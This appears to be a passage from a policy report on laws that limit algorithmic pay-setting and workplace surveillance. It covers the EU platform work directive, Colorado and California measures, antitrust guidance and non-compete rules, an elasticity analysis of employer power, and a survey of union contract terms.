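Its limits on setting pay separately for each worker are weaker. Platforms have to disclose the main factors in automated pay decisions, how much each one counts, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. They may not collect data on people who are neither working nor offering to work, so a ride-hailing company could not use a driver's off-duty movements to guess how badly she needs money. But it could still use the trips she has accepted and refused, which are probably a better guide to the lowest pay she would accept. The rules on algorithms do not stop a platform from offering two drivers different pay for the same trip, provided it discloses how it sets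 pay.

The EU's platform work directive requires a person, not software, to make any decision to close a worker's account. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA 2024). This rule could limit the kind of monitoring that lengthened drivers' days in Nairobi. However, the directive covers only platforms, so it does not apply to a call centre or warehouse that uses similar software on its own staff.

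Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska also reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers.

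Subcontracting may weaken the rules in practice. The directive requires governments to protect people who work through a subcontractor as fully as those who work directly for a platform. But in *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour and report that the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, wants food-delivery platforms to employ their workers directly.

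### American states and pay based on personal data

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), a bill that would have banned employers from setting a person's wage with an algorithm that relied substantially on surveillance data, such as her personal characteristics or online behaviour. Employers could still have varied pay by seniority or by the tasks a worker had to do, if they told workers which data they used and how. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June (Solomon, *Polis vetoes three progressive bills*, 2026).

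Colorado's HB26-1210 would have barred employers from cutting a worker's pay based on a prediction that the worker would stay anyway. Kilgarriff (2026) stresses that the bill did not ban differences in pay as such, in *Colorado HB26-1210*, a law firm's note written before the bill was vetoed. The bill also would not have stopped an employer from using its power to pay everyone the same low wage.

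A ban on individual pay can also eliminate jobs. In the example of the ten workers, a ban would bring back the single wage of $14 and return $10 an hour in rents to the original five, but the five newcomers would lose their jobs. A $14 minimum wage that still allowed individual pay would return the same $10 and keep all ten employed, because the firm would pay the original five $14 and the others between $15 and $19. Unlike a ban, though, this policy would require a legislature to find the right minimum for each job.

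Lawmakers in several other states, including California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Maryland, have proposed rules on AI and pay, according to the CHRO Association's *States Throw Spotlight on Use of AI for Compensation Decisions*, an undated list from a group for heads of human resources. None of the proposals had become law when the group compiled the list.

California has gone further on monitoring and dismissal. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. One prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and when they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Another restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions, which could stop California employers from basing bonuses on a worker's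 mood, as union representatives say some British call centres do. A third generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

Human review of dismissals could have a small effect on pay. In the vehicle-tracker example, the firm had to pay $19.40 an hour when it caught and fired shirkers at a rate of 2 a year. If human review halved that rate, the firm would have to pay $19.80. But review may mostly prevent unfair dismissals, which would make the job more secure without raising the wage.

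If AI causes a mass layoff, California's remaining law requires the employer to say so in the layoff notice. The law doesn't help a worker whose employer uses the threat of AI to hold down her pay, since that employer hasn't laid anyone off.

Even these limited protections are unusual in the United States. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says there had been no rules on employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management. Employers may also not comply with a law once it passes. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that few employers comply with New York City's pioneering law on AI in hiring.

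### Antitrust and non-compete clauses

Antitrust law helps most when rival employers use the same pay software and stop competing for workers. In January 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned in guidelines that employers may break the law by exchanging pay data through software, even if they are free to ignore the software's recommendations. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the main recent appeals rulings on shared algorithms concerned hotel prices, not pay. The warning does not apply to an employer that sets pay with its own software and data.

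A non-compete clause stops a worker from joining a rival for some time after she leaves. An AI search tool can't help her if the clause bars her from taking the jobs it finds. In the example of the longer list of employers, removing a clause that cut a worker's possible employers from two to one would raise her pay by $1.82 an hour.

The FTC tried to ban nearly all non-compete clauses in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. That leaves most regulation to the states, some of which set new limits on the clauses in 2026, according to NTD's *States Roll Out New Workplace Laws* (2026). Naidu and Posner warn that a complete ban could hurt some workers, because firms may be less willing to train people or trust them with trade secrets. Critics have therefore been more comfortable with banning the clauses for low-skilled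 workers.

Naidu and Posner's main argument is that antitrust cannot remove most employer power, because much of it comes from the difficulty of finding jobs and the differences between them. They write a firm's elasticity as

1/η = 1/f + s/m

where s is the firm's share of local jobs, m is the market-wide elasticity, and f is the η that the firm would face if concentration disappeared. They take an η of 1.08 and an average share of 9% from a study by Webber, and an m of 2.8 from work by Bartik. Removing all concentration would then raise η only to 1.12. The table also shows the results with the Oregon estimate of η, where the average share is 8.2%, and with the lower m of 0.5 that Azar, Berry and Marinescu found.

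| η now | Market-wide elasticity (m) | η without concentration | Worker's share now | Worker's share without concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 2.8 | 1.12 | 52% | 53% |
| 1.08 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 52% | 57% |
| 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 81% | 83% |
| 4.2 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 81% | 93% |

The argument is strong in the first three rows and fails in the last. Naidu and Posner consider elasticities as low as 0.5 less relevant because they describe the supply of labour to the whole economy. But the estimate by Azar, Berry and Marinescu is for a single occupation in a single commuting area, the kind of market that matters here. Antitrust could therefore matter more than Naidu and Posner suggest, at least where η is not already very low.

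Antitrust law would still have practical limits. Courts rarely break up employers, and they would have to examine each town and occupation separately to judge how a merger affects wages. Naidu and Posner add that Uber gained power over drivers by using technology to isolate and monitor them, without merging with another company. They would rely more on minimum wages, unions, and wage boards, which set minimum pay for a whole industry or occupation.

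### What union contracts cover

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members from January and February 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one term on automated management or surveillance, and 42% did not know whether it did. The true share could therefore be much higher, although members cannot easily use protections they don't know about.

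The most common term, which 23% of members reported, required employers to notify workers before introducing a tool. In addition, 18% said employers had to explain how they would use the data. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data. That is the lowest figure in the detailed results, although the report's summary lists a right to see the data as the rarest term. Most members who reported any terms had only one or two.

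These terms can protect a worker from losing a bonus because of a wrong score, and advance notice gives a union time to bargain. But none of the six terms in the survey directly limits how employers use the data to set pay. A firm could notify everyone about a new tracker, explain it fully, and still cut the premium it pays for effort from $1.60 an hour to 40 cents. To prevent that, the union would have to bargain over the wage.

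Such terms appeared in 51% of contracts from 2021 or earlier and 36% of those from 2024 or 2025, so unions do not seem to have won more of them as AI spread. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have such a term, even after controls for industry and union, but this does not show that the preparations won it. The terms were no more common in the industries where workers reported the most monitoring, such as transport and retail. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most monitored workers would lack this protection even if every union contract included it.
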